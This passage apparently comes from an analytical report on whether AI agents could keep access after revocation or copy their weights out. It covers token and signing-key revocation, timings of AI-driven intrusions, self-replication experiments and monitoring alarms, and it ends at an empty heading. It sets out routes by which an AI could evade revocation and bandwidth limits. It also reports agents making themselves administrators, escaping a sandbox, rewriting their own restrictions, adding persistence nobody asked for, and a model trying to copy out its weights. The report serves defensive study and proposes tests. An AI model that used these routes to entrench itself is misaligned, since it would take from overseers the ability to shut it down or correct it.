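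The record of what each identity did also became less useful. Valid tokens should come only from Microsoft's identity system, but the group made its own tokens, so that system had no record of issuing them. The State Department caught the intrusion from a different record of who had opened which emails. It could see that record only because it paid for a more expensive licence.

Replacing the key seems to have worked. Almost immediately afterwards, Microsoft saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which it would probably not have needed to do if its tokens still worked. The Board cites this as evidence that both the 24 June and 27 June steps worked, so it is hard to tell whether the group kept any access in the three days in between. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The Board was also concerned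 that the group might have taken other keys.

This case also offers some support for central control. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the key would have stopped working two years before its first known misuse. As in FlipIt, regular replacement would have worked even though nobody had detected the intruder. And once Microsoft understood the problem, it had only one key to replace, rather than hundreds of separate credentials to trace.

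AI agents can use the same method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, one of OpenAI's models used signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind to make itself an administrator.

Replacing a root signing key (the key all the others depend on) is harder than replacing a password, because every legitimate user relies on it too. In a planned replacement, the provider announces the new key, starts signing with it, and keeps accepting the old one until the tokens signed with it have expired, so users notice nothing. This overlap can be about an hour if tokens last one hour, but has to be more than a day if they last 28 hours.

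If an intruder has the old key, the provider has to immediately reject everything signed with it, including legitimate tokens. Employees have to sign in again, and programs that run unattended may fail until they get new tokens or someone restarts them. Some services keep their own copy of the key used to check signatures. Until those copies are updated, the services may refuse new tokens and keep accepting forged ones. This disruption gives the people in charge a reason to wait for firmer evidence, which also lengthens the decision stage.

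A company can make its signing key much harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the identity provider could still ask the device to sign tokens, but would lose that ability when the defenders regained control. The defenders would then have to cancel the tokens the device had signed for the intruder, which it could have logged, but that is much better than having to replace a key that someone has copied.

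### Which routes central control closes

The maintenance agent is unlikely to keep its access if it stays within the central service. Its tokens expire within hours, it can't renew them, and any account it created through the service appears in the records. Central control therefore blocks the simplest way to reach the second rung of entrenchment, in which an agent uses its own permissions to create a backup credential for itself.

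Central identity control helps much less with credentials that other systems issued. The agent might have copied a supplier's key from an old settings file, or added a login key directly to a machine, as METR's attacker did. Disabling the agent's account would leave both keys working. The company would have to find the supplier's key and ask the supplier to cancel it, and search the machine for the login key.

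Central control also does not stop jobs the agent has already scheduled, which may run under the machine's identity rather than the agent's. An agent with a copy of the signing key can bypass the central service entirely until someone replaces the key. An AI trying to survive revocation would have good reason to look for one of these routes instead of making more tokens.

The measurements so far don't show how often such routes exist. ERNW and Leon each revoked access they knew about and timed how long it took to end. Nobody in those tests was trying to keep the access, and there were no hidden backups to find. The Trivy and METR cases show that a forgotten credential can matter, but people write about failed revocations far more often than successful ones, so the cases don't show how often it does.

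A better test would extend the stand-down drill, in which a company orders its AI agents to stop and checks that they have lost access. Over a weekend, outside testers with an ordinary agent's permissions would create as many harmless backup credentials as they could. On Monday, the security team would revoke the agent's access without knowing what the testers had done. The testers would then record when each backup stopped working and check again after a month.

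The most useful result would be the time until the last backup stopped working, since the average could look excellent even if one key still worked. The drill would also have to cover many companies, with and without central identity control. If 60 drills left no working backup after a month, backups would probably last that long at fewer than 5% of similar companies. People worried about entrenchment would then have to base their argument on stolen signing keys, copies of the model and agents more capable than the testers. If a backup still worked at one in five companies even with central control, shortening the life of tokens would make little difference.

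## How fast AI agents gain persistence and backup credentials

Slow revocation helps an AI only if the AI can do something useful in the meantime. During 2026, Microsoft, Google and several security companies published timings of intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work. Most of these timings measure access time, which runs from the start of an intrusion until the intruder reaches data, secrets or administrator rights. The dispute over revocation depends on entrenchment time, which runs from the first misuse of access until the intruder has something that would still work after the original access was gone. The two can differ widely. For example, a thief who copies a database in five minutes and never returns has a short access time but has not entrenched.

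### How quickly AI-driven intruders get in

Several of the timings involve ARTEX, a free program that companies can use to test their own defences. Its author published it on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The operator sets a goal and connects a language model, and a team of agents plans and carries out the steps.

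One of the shortest access times comes from an attack on a cloud vault that Microsoft disclosed on 5 November. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) says the agents worked for human attackers. One agent searched GitHub for credentials that developers had published by mistake, found an application's credential, and used it to sign in as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, it began taking data from the vault. Some of its requests failed because of a technical error, but it corrected them and got through about 28 seconds later. Help Net Security reports that no person helped it. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes is a single observed case, not an average.

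In an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, the FBI gave a longer figure, saying that in some intrusions attackers went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. Security experts noted that these were the fastest cases, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. The FBI took the figure from Microsoft's data, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, so the alert is weaker confirmation than an independent measurement would be. Microsoft had reported such times for Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

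Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes Google's best-known case, in which an attacker, probably a criminal, had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. From there the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The agents looked for weaknesses and fixed technical problems by themselves, but a person had written the prompt and the agents' instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. In another case Google's researchers described, attackers went from one compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes.

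The secrets in the cloud vault might have served as backup credentials, although no one has published whether any did. The credentials in Google's case belonged to other organisations, so they would have given the attacker access to those organisations' systems but would not have preserved access to the original cloud account.

### How quickly they create backup access

The best measurement of how long entrenchment takes comes from an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that makes software for IT providers. ConnectWise's cloud backup service copies customers' email and files, so customers had given its apps broad, standing access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. In October 2026, attackers stole credentials for those apps. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which it says used ARTEX. Huntress, a security company that monitors some of the customers, reports in *AI, Scripts,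 Operator* that its own data fits Microsoft's account, and describes automated scripts with a person steering them.

IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that a ConnectWise app began making itself an administrator of one customer's account at 03:44 UTC on 15 October. Within about five minutes, it had the highest administrator role and had added new credentials to two other trusted apps in that account. Those credentials were valid until 2028, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026).

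ConnectWise noticed the wider problem the same day. It shut off the backup service's access at 05:00 on 17 October and took Cloud Management, the product the app belonged to, offline about eight hours later, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. That was about 57 hours after the app had made itself an administrator. Disabling the app did not affect the new credentials. ConnectWise could not search for them because they were in customers' accounts, which it could not see into, so each customer had to do its own search.

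Huntress had found and removed the rogue backup credential by 19 October, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*, so it lasted about four days at most. One of the two apps the intruder chose belonged to Huntress, which made the search easier. Huntress saw the same procedure in a second customer's account and called it "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate". An intruder who chose more carefully might have kept access for longer.

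Some evidence suggests that Storm-0940 entrenched itself elsewhere too. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft's conclusion that the group "achieved privileged cloud persistence at many organizations in a brief time", but Microsoft gave no count. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's later report on ARTEX, reports that in at least one of the under-three-hour cases, the intruders also added a credential to an application and assigned the top administrator role. Microsoft has also seen ARTEX users install hidden remote-control programs on servers, but the summary does not cover how quickly or for how long.

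The table below also includes the agents at OpenAI, because nobody had told them to take over the package service.

| Case | Who directed it | What the clock measures | Time | Backup access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud vault | Unnamed attackers | Start of search to first data taken | 5 minutes | None reported |
| Storm-0940's fastest attacks | State-aligned group | First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours | New credentials in some cases; lifetime unknown |
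| Google's credential case | Probably a criminal | Start of planning to thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | Other organisations' credentials; lifetime unknown |
| ConnectWise customer | Storm-0940 | App becoming administrator to two new credentials | About 5 minutes | Removed within about 4 days |
| OpenAI's package service | Nobody | Gaining control to first new account | 13 minutes | Lasted about 9 days |

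The short times in the last two rows are measured from when the intruder already had a way in. They exclude the time it took to steal the ConnectWise credentials, which nobody has established, and the weeks that agents at OpenAI had already spent using the package service.

### How human intruders compare

People could also set up footholds quickly before AI agents existed. The DFIR Report's *From ScreenConnect to Hive Ransomware in 61 Hours* (2023) describes an intrusion from October 2022 in which a victim opened a file disguised as a document. The file installed a remote-control program, which gave the intruder a foothold almost immediately. The intruder began exploring about an hour later and locked the victim's files for ransom 61 hours after gaining access.

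In that case the intruder gained a foothold almost immediately, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. AI agents can shorten these later stages because they do not sleep, wait for a colleague or stop to look up an error. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, on a weekend. But this comparison is a poor basis for estimating how much faster agents are, because it relies on one human intrusion from 2022 and the intruders had different goals.

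AI-driven intrusions can also be slow. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack on a company's cloud systems by an intruder who held two applications' credentials. Microsoft concluded from the timing that software carried out the steps, and the security company Sysdig had earlier found signs of a language model in the same group's tools. The intruder used one application's credentials to map the systems for about 15.5 hours, averaging one successful operation every three minutes. The intruder then used the other's to attempt more than 150 operations in 35 minutes, deleting data and collecting storage keys.

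The mapping took over 25 times as long as the attack that followed. The intruder also failed to delete the company's databases because it used an unsupported version of an interface. The agent in the cloud vault case corrected this kind of error in 28 seconds. Locks on some resources blocked other deletions.

Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an intrusion at Barracuda, a security company, that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. That is roughly one account every four and a half hours, much slower than five minutes, but 44 hours is still less than the 75 hours that revocation took in the Friday example.

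### Failed attempts and easy targets

Security companies mostly publish attacks that at least partly succeeded, and the fastest of those get the most attention. Many more attacks fail. Before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, and none succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The group's speed was useful only once it had working credentials. With ConnectWise's stolen credentials, it signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes.

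Another China-linked group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key points. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or less than 5%, but may have missed others.

Entrenchment may be rarer still. Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins to 162 ConnectWise customers' accounts but described new backup credentials in only two. The intruders may not have wanted to return to the rest, or Huntress may not have examined every account as closely.

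Amazon's November 2026 report adds evidence from decoys. According to Black Engineer, Amazon ran decoys that imitated AI model services from 3 October to 5 November. Attackers' ARTEX agents connected to them and sent records of their own campaigns, a serious mistake for an intruder that needs to stay hidden. The report doesn't give a failure rate, however, and part of it supports the entrenchment argument. In the most significant ARTEX campaign Amazon saw, agents stole keys to AI models and used them to search for more keys.

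That is a form of backup access outside the victim's systems. ARTEX can already switch automatically to another provider or key when one runs out, according to @IT. The feature is meant to deal with usage limits, but it could also keep an agent running after one provider cuts it off.

The victims also had ordinary weaknesses. The agent in the cloud vault case found a working credential in public code, and the South Korean financial companies that criminals attacked with ARTEX lacked basic protections such as a second login check. A better-run company might have stopped these attacks at the start. But such weaknesses are common. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025.

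People chose the targets in most of these cases, and as of September Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real victims. In one exception, nobody chose the target. A researcher was testing ARTEX when the agent got out of its isolated environment and took customer data from the internal sales application of WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers. The application accepted a predictable credential, and the company's monitoring did not flag the activity. WorkOS has not reported that the agent created any backup access, so the case is better evidence of how an agent might get in than of whether it would try to stay.

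These speeds, like those at Hugging Face, come from noisy attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", although future versions may be quieter.

### An AI that starts with legitimate credentials

Most of these attacks failed to get valid credentials, which the company has already given its maintenance agent. The agent would not have to guess a password or find a leaked key, so the failure rates of break-ins are weak evidence about its chances of entrenching itself.

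How quickly an AI agent could entrench itself would depend mainly on its permissions. If its job includes creating accounts and keys, the ConnectWise and OpenAI cases suggest that it could create a backup credential within minutes. If its permissions are narrow, it first has to gain wider ones, which took up to three hours in Storm-0940's fastest attacks and most of a day at Hugging Face. Least privilege could therefore give defenders several more hours, even if it did not stop the agent.

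The agent could also look for existing credentials instead of creating new ones. In a controlled test described by Help Net Security, GitGuardian's researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated code store containing nine credentials. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, and it began looking within 6 to 13 seconds. It did this even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the code's security, without mentioning credentials. However, an agent assessing security has good reason to look for exposed secrets, and an agent with a different job might not. The model also declined to use the credentials it found, so the researchers did not learn whether it could have kept access that way.

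The ConnectWise attack also shows how backup access could look like routine work. Huntress saw other ConnectWise apps give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 organisations, and the evidence suggests ConnectWise's own automation did this. A security team that treated every such change as an attack would have disabled a lot of working software.

Five minutes is shorter than almost any response that involves a person. In the Friday example, the decision alone took two hours. Collecting evidence can add more time. The FBI advises companies to save their logs before they revoke an intruder's credentials, although it says this should not delay emergency containment.

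An agent with permission to create credentials would therefore usually have a backup before people could revoke its access, unless an automatic rule stopped it from creating one. There is much less evidence about whether the backup would survive the search that follows. The backups in the table with known lifetimes lasted between a few days and nine days, but those are only the ones somebody found. The timings are also for keys and accounts, not copies of a model.

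### How to measure entrenchment time

A company could measure entrenchment time directly in a sealed copy of its own systems. Testers would give an agent the credentials it normally uses and tell it to keep its access for as long as possible. The clock would start at the agent's first action outside its assigned work. In some runs the testers would revoke the original credentials after five minutes, and in others after an hour or a day. The result for each revocation time *t* would be

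*S*(*t*) = runs in which the agent still has access ÷ all runs with revocation at time *t*

Suppose that in a hypothetical test, the agent keeps access in 2 of 40 runs when testers revoke its credentials after five minutes, and in 30 of 40 when they wait an hour. Cutting the response time from an hour to five minutes would then reduce the risk of the agent keeping access from 75% to 5%. If the agent instead kept access in 30 of 40 runs even when testers responded after five minutes, a somewhat faster response would achieve little. The company would do better to remove the agent's permission to create credentials or to improve its own search for backup credentials.

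The company could also test the search by ending each run like the weekend drill, with a security team looking for backups it has not been told about. It would count every run, including those in which the agent made no progress, so the results would not favour successful attacks as the published cases do. The results would measure only whether an agent could entrench itself, because the testers would have told it to try.

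The testers should also give the same task to skilled people and to a simple script. If the script entrenched itself as quickly as the agent, the danger would come mainly from the permissions, and the company could reduce it without knowing anything about AI. The agent's abilities would matter more if it succeeded in unfamiliar systems where the script failed.

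## Whether an AI could copy itself out in time

A backup credential is usually a few hundred bytes long, so an agent can send one anywhere almost instantly. Copying a model takes much longer, because the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take up a trillion bytes or more. The copy is also useless without enough accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. But an AI that copied its weights and secured enough accelerators to run them would reach the third rung of entrenchment, where its original owner has no credential left to revoke.

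The maintenance agent could not copy itself out without first breaking into the computers of the company that developed the model, where its weights are stored. Copying out a frontier model is therefore mainly a risk inside AI companies, where agents may work on the same networks as the weights. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their weights.

### How long a copy takes

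The time it takes to send a file is

*time* = 8 × *size* / *bandwidth*

Here the size is in bytes and the bandwidth (connection speed) is in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits, since a byte has eight bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, one terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Bandwidth | A 500-byte key | A 119 GB model | A 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Under a millisecond | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
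| 100 megabits per second | Under a millisecond | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | Under a millisecond | 26 hours | 9 days |

The AI also needs somewhere to run the copy. To work at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of its accelerators. A common type holds 80 GB, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, plus some memory for the text it is working on. Six newer accelerators with 192 GB each would also be enough.

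Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but some open ones are in this range. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes and need 19 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the size but usually makes the model slightly worse.

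### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Because weights are so large, a company can make them harder to steal by capping how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It hopes eventually to set them so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. Security systems can also detect unusual traffic and block it. The announcement gave no figure for the limits, and Anthropic conceded in an accompanying report that the first version of its new protections would almost certainly not be perfect.

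For the limit to stop a theft by itself, copying has to take longer than the revocation latency, *L*:

*bandwidth* < 8 × *size* / *L*

In the Friday example, *L* was 75 hours, so a company protecting a one-terabyte model would need a limit below about 30 megabits per second (Mbps). At 10 Mbps, the agent would have sent only a third of the file when it lost access. At 100 Mbps, it would have finished on Saturday. A 119 GB model would need a limit of about 3.5 Mbps.

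Even a strict bandwidth limit fails if the defenders take too long to respond. Agents controlled OpenAI's package service for nine days, almost exactly the time needed to send a terabyte at 10 megabits per second, although nothing suggests that those agents had access to any model weights.

The limit also has to cover every route out, including indirect ones like OpenAI's package service. The computers that answer customers need the weights too, so their limit has to be high enough to let the answers through. A service that sends a million words a second, at about six bytes each, uses 48 megabits per second. Detecting a slow theft of the weights within that traffic is harder than guarding a computer that only stores them.

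### Early tests of self-replication

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to replicate, including obtaining resources, getting its weights out, running them on new machines and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

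That measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, against simple security defenses, so no model had to copy itself from start to finish. Models did badly at passing identity checks at companies that rent out computers.

AISI has since found that success on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. In another 2025 study, an open model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the machine it was copying itself to.

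### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in May 2026. In each run, an agent started on one machine and had to break into another, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. The second machine had suitable accelerators and one planted security flaw. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack but not what the flaw was. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

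The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open model of about 119 GB, because they could not copy their own weights, which were on their developers' computers. No defenders were present, and the target had no intrusion detection.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
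| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 runs | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 runs | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 runs | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 runs | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 runs | 29 (81%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it copied itself in only 7% of all its runs.

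The Claude models improved at copying rather than at breaking in. Opus 4 took over the target every time but usually failed to move the weights or start the model. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced a working copy in 29 of the 35 runs in which it gained control. An agent that already has legitimate access to a second machine doesn't need to break in, so copying is the more relevant skill for it.

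Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread without help from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, on average less than an hour per copy. Longer chains of copies were less reliable in the main tests, where Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps.

### What the critics say

O'Reilly compared Palisade's test network to soft jelly and pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that it was "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to replicate, because a model that large would need so many resources.

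Air and colleagues accept much of this. They say real targets would have more defences and few servers on the internet have suitable accelerators. They expect the main obstacle would be finding one that an agent could break into. Palisade also built a simulator in which copies multiply into the thousands within hours, but calls the results an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade's main reply is that these barriers won't last because models are quickly getting better at hacking, although defences are improving too.

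The two sides disagree more about whether anyone would notice the traffic. O'Reilly expects it to give the AI away. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI often move large models around, and that their own agents used several transfer methods, so there is no single pattern to look for. They add that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report from the security company Mandiant found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

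The ten-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and most intruders do not move 119 GB at once. Which side is right probably also depends on the company. The transfer would stand out at an accounting firm, but the firm is unlikely to own the accelerators. An AI company's data centre has the accelerators, and the transfer might look routine there, but a leading AI company also has the strongest reason to limit its outbound bandwidth.

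An AI could rent computers instead of hacking into them. Air and colleagues estimate that two 80 GB accelerators rent for $5 to $8 an hour together, so 13 accelerators would cost about $800 to $1,250 a day, far less than the value of the stolen credits METR's attacker used. Identity checks are a bigger obstacle than price, given how models did on RepliBench. But an AI using a stolen cloud account would not have to pass them, because the account's owner already has.

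### A worm that runs on stolen accelerators

Another experiment lasted for days instead of hours. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that used a language model to work out how to attack each machine. The model, an open one from 2025, fits on a single 80 GB accelerator. The researchers released the worm 15 times on a sealed network of 33 machines, each with at least one security flaw and no active defences.

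After seven days, the worm had copied itself to an average of 20 machines. It took about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to make hundreds of calls to plan and carry out each attack. Defenders would have much longer to respond than they did with Code Red, although faster models would shorten that time.

Most of these copies did not include the model. Only five machines on the network were meant to have accelerators, and in the main experiment all the copies used a shared pool of models that the researchers ran. Guan and colleagues tested full copying separately by giving the agent administrator credentials for a machine with an accelerator. The agent set up a working model and a new copy of the worm in 22 of 32 attempts. It copied the worm's software alone in 30 of 32.

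In two runs, the agent made its copy persistent without being asked to. In one, it set the copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it. In the other, it scheduled a task that kept relaunching the copy, even after the original process had ended. The researchers had told the agent to keep a working copy running, and it seems to have inferred that persistence would help. This supports the view that an AI can entrench itself as a by-product of another goal, but two cases are too few to show how often it would.

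In one experimental run, a single copy of the worm that survived a shutdown was enough to restart its spread. The researchers had mistakenly packed the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's software, and the worm found them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one. That copy still had the passwords and shared them with its new copies, and the worm spread through the network again. The researchers excluded this run from their results. Changing the passwords before stopping the copies would probably have slowed the second outbreak, since the surviving copy would have had to break into each machine again.

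Agents also rewrote some of the restrictions in their own software, including a list of machines they were not allowed to attack. They did not get past the barriers the researchers had put outside the agents' machines, so a limit on outbound bandwidth should also run on equipment the AI cannot control.

### Small models on cheap devices

Smaller models are easier to copy. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that such models might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past pace, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end*. In Anthropic's tests, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole process reliably.

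Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* describes two of Anthropic's experiments. In one, researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV devices costing about $55 each. In the other, one model directed the spread of a different model on a controlled virtual network and reached all eight available machines in four of five trials. Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models also replicated from start to finish, but in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

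According to Mediafax, Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research technically interesting but did not think that running a model on cheap televisions was a major threat in itself. Anthropic expects self-copying systems to spread slowly and to depend on unreliable devices. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's concern that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" because it would have no central off switch.

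### How far the evidence has moved

The International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control. It added that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face changed the evidence on persistence within five months. The evidence on self-replication has also changed, but mostly through experiments on test networks. Models can now copy an open model of about 119 GB to an undefended machine, and the more capable ones usually succeed. None of these experiments involved a closed frontier model copying its own weights, or a security team trying to stop the copying.

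The tests also give little evidence about whether models would choose to replicate, because the researchers told them to. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

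### Ways round a full copy

An AI that could not get a terabyte of weights out might instead start a smaller open model on another machine and give it instructions, notes and keys. These might take up 10 megabytes, which would take 8 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second, so a bandwidth limit would make little difference. The new machine could download the model from a public site. In some of Palisade's runs, agents did this instead of copying the weights across, although nobody had suggested it.

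The smaller model would be less capable and might not cooperate. Qwen3.5-122B refused most of Palisade's requests to attack the first target, although rewording the requests could overcome such refusals. But if the smaller model did cooperate, no AI company could cut it off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) makes this point about human attackers, who can run GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead of buying stolen keys to a hosted model.

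The AI could also leave instructions and stolen keys for other instances of a hosted model, much as the July 2026 agents left notes for each other. Those instances would have the full ability of a frontier model, and the AI wouldn't need to move any weights, but the company hosting the model can close the account once it identifies it. Identifying the account may take a while. METR's stolen key, for example, worked for three weeks.

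Finally, an AI inside its developer's network could start unauthorised instances there. Limits on outgoing bandwidth wouldn't prevent this, because the weights would never leave the network. The developer owns the machines and can switch them off, but to find every instance it needs a complete list of where its models are running, which OpenAI lacked in July.

| What keeps running | What has to leave the network | Who could end it |
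|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a closed frontier model | About a terabyte or more | The owner of the new machines, or the authorities |
| Smaller open model with the AI's notes | A few megabytes | The owner of the new machines, or the authorities |
| Hosted instances using stolen keys | A few megabytes or less | The model's provider, or the owner of the keys |
| Unauthorised instances inside the developer | Nothing | The developer |

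The easier routes therefore leave the AI either continuing as a weaker model or depending on a company that can cut it off. Only a full copy on outside machines avoids both problems, and it is the hardest to make. Rohlf's argument that an AI would struggle to find enough hardware still applies to a full copy of a frontier model, but much less to a model that fits on one accelerator.

### How to test a frontier-sized copy

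An AI company could test the theft without risking its weights. It would put a file of random numbers, as large as its best model, behind the same protections as the real weights. It would then give an agent the access its research agents normally have and tell it to get the file out. The security team would not know when the test was happening. The result would be

*share copied* = *data sent before access ended* / *size of the file*

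If the agent never gets more than 5% of a one-terabyte file out, the company could say that its defences have a wide margin, at least against that agent. If the agent gets 60% out in one run, it might have copied out all of a model slightly over half that size. The company should also repeat the test with smaller files, since some of its models are smaller and therefore easier to copy.

A second test would start where the first ends. Researchers would give an agent a large open model, such as GLM-5.2, and ask it to find enough accelerators and keep the model running for a month. The agent would work in a realistic copy of a cloud market, with identity checks, bills and staff who investigate abuse. If agents usually failed, stealing the weights would not be enough for a frontier model to survive outside its developer. If they succeeded in both tests, an AI company could no longer rely on the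 size of its weights for protection, and would have to catch the agent before the transfer finished.

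## Whether monitoring would raise the alarm and anyone would act on it

To stop an agent before it creates a backup credential or finishes copying a model, monitoring must raise an alarm and someone must act on it. Either step can fail. OpenAI's staff received an alarm on 27 June but let the test continue. After agents stole the signing key on 13 July, no alarm came for six days.

### What can set off an alarm

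Most alarms start with a record of something unusual. The maintenance agent could do several things that would trigger one, but nearly all of them have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What the agent does | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual identity calls | Asks the identity provider for a role it has never needed | A new task needs wider access |
| Network scan | Contacts many machines to see which ones respond | It is looking for the machine it has to repair |
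| New account or key | Creates a second administrator account | Creating accounts is part of its job |
| Large outbound transfer | Sends far more data out than usual | A scheduled backup |
| Written reasoning | Writes that it needs another way in if its account stops working | It is planning for an ordinary outage |
| Decoy credential | Tries a fake key that no real task requires | Hardly any |

A network scan triggered an alarm at OpenAI on 27 June, and unusual identity calls triggered another on 19 July. The company is now adding decoys, which produce few false alarms because nobody has a good reason to touch them. But decoys cannot detect an agent that never comes across one.

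Written reasoning is the only signal in the table that can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. It is also the only one the agent produces itself, so its value depends on the agent continuing to write down its plans.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers intrusions the company investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, as often happens when attackers demand a ransom. A summary on longform.social gives a median of 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when outsiders told them.

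In Mandiant's data, an intruder typically goes undetected for 14 days, which would be more than enough time for anything the agents did at OpenAI or Hugging Face. Both companies noticed the July agents sooner than that. The agents were noisy, while most of the intruders in Mandiant's data were people, and many of them worked quietly.

The maintenance agent has more in common with another group in the report, North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their employers give them credentials, so they don't have to break in. The median dwell time in these cases was 122 days, the same as for espionage. An employer can monitor an AI agent far more closely than a remote worker, for example by recording every command and reading its reasoning. Still, the figure suggests that intruders are hard to notice when their access is legitimate.

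Long dwell times also make eviction harder. Mandiant found that intrusions using one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time a company starts looking, it may have deleted the records of which accounts the intruder created. The true dwell times are probably longer than these figures, because Mandiant can only investigate intrusions that somebody eventually notices.

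### What monitoring has caught

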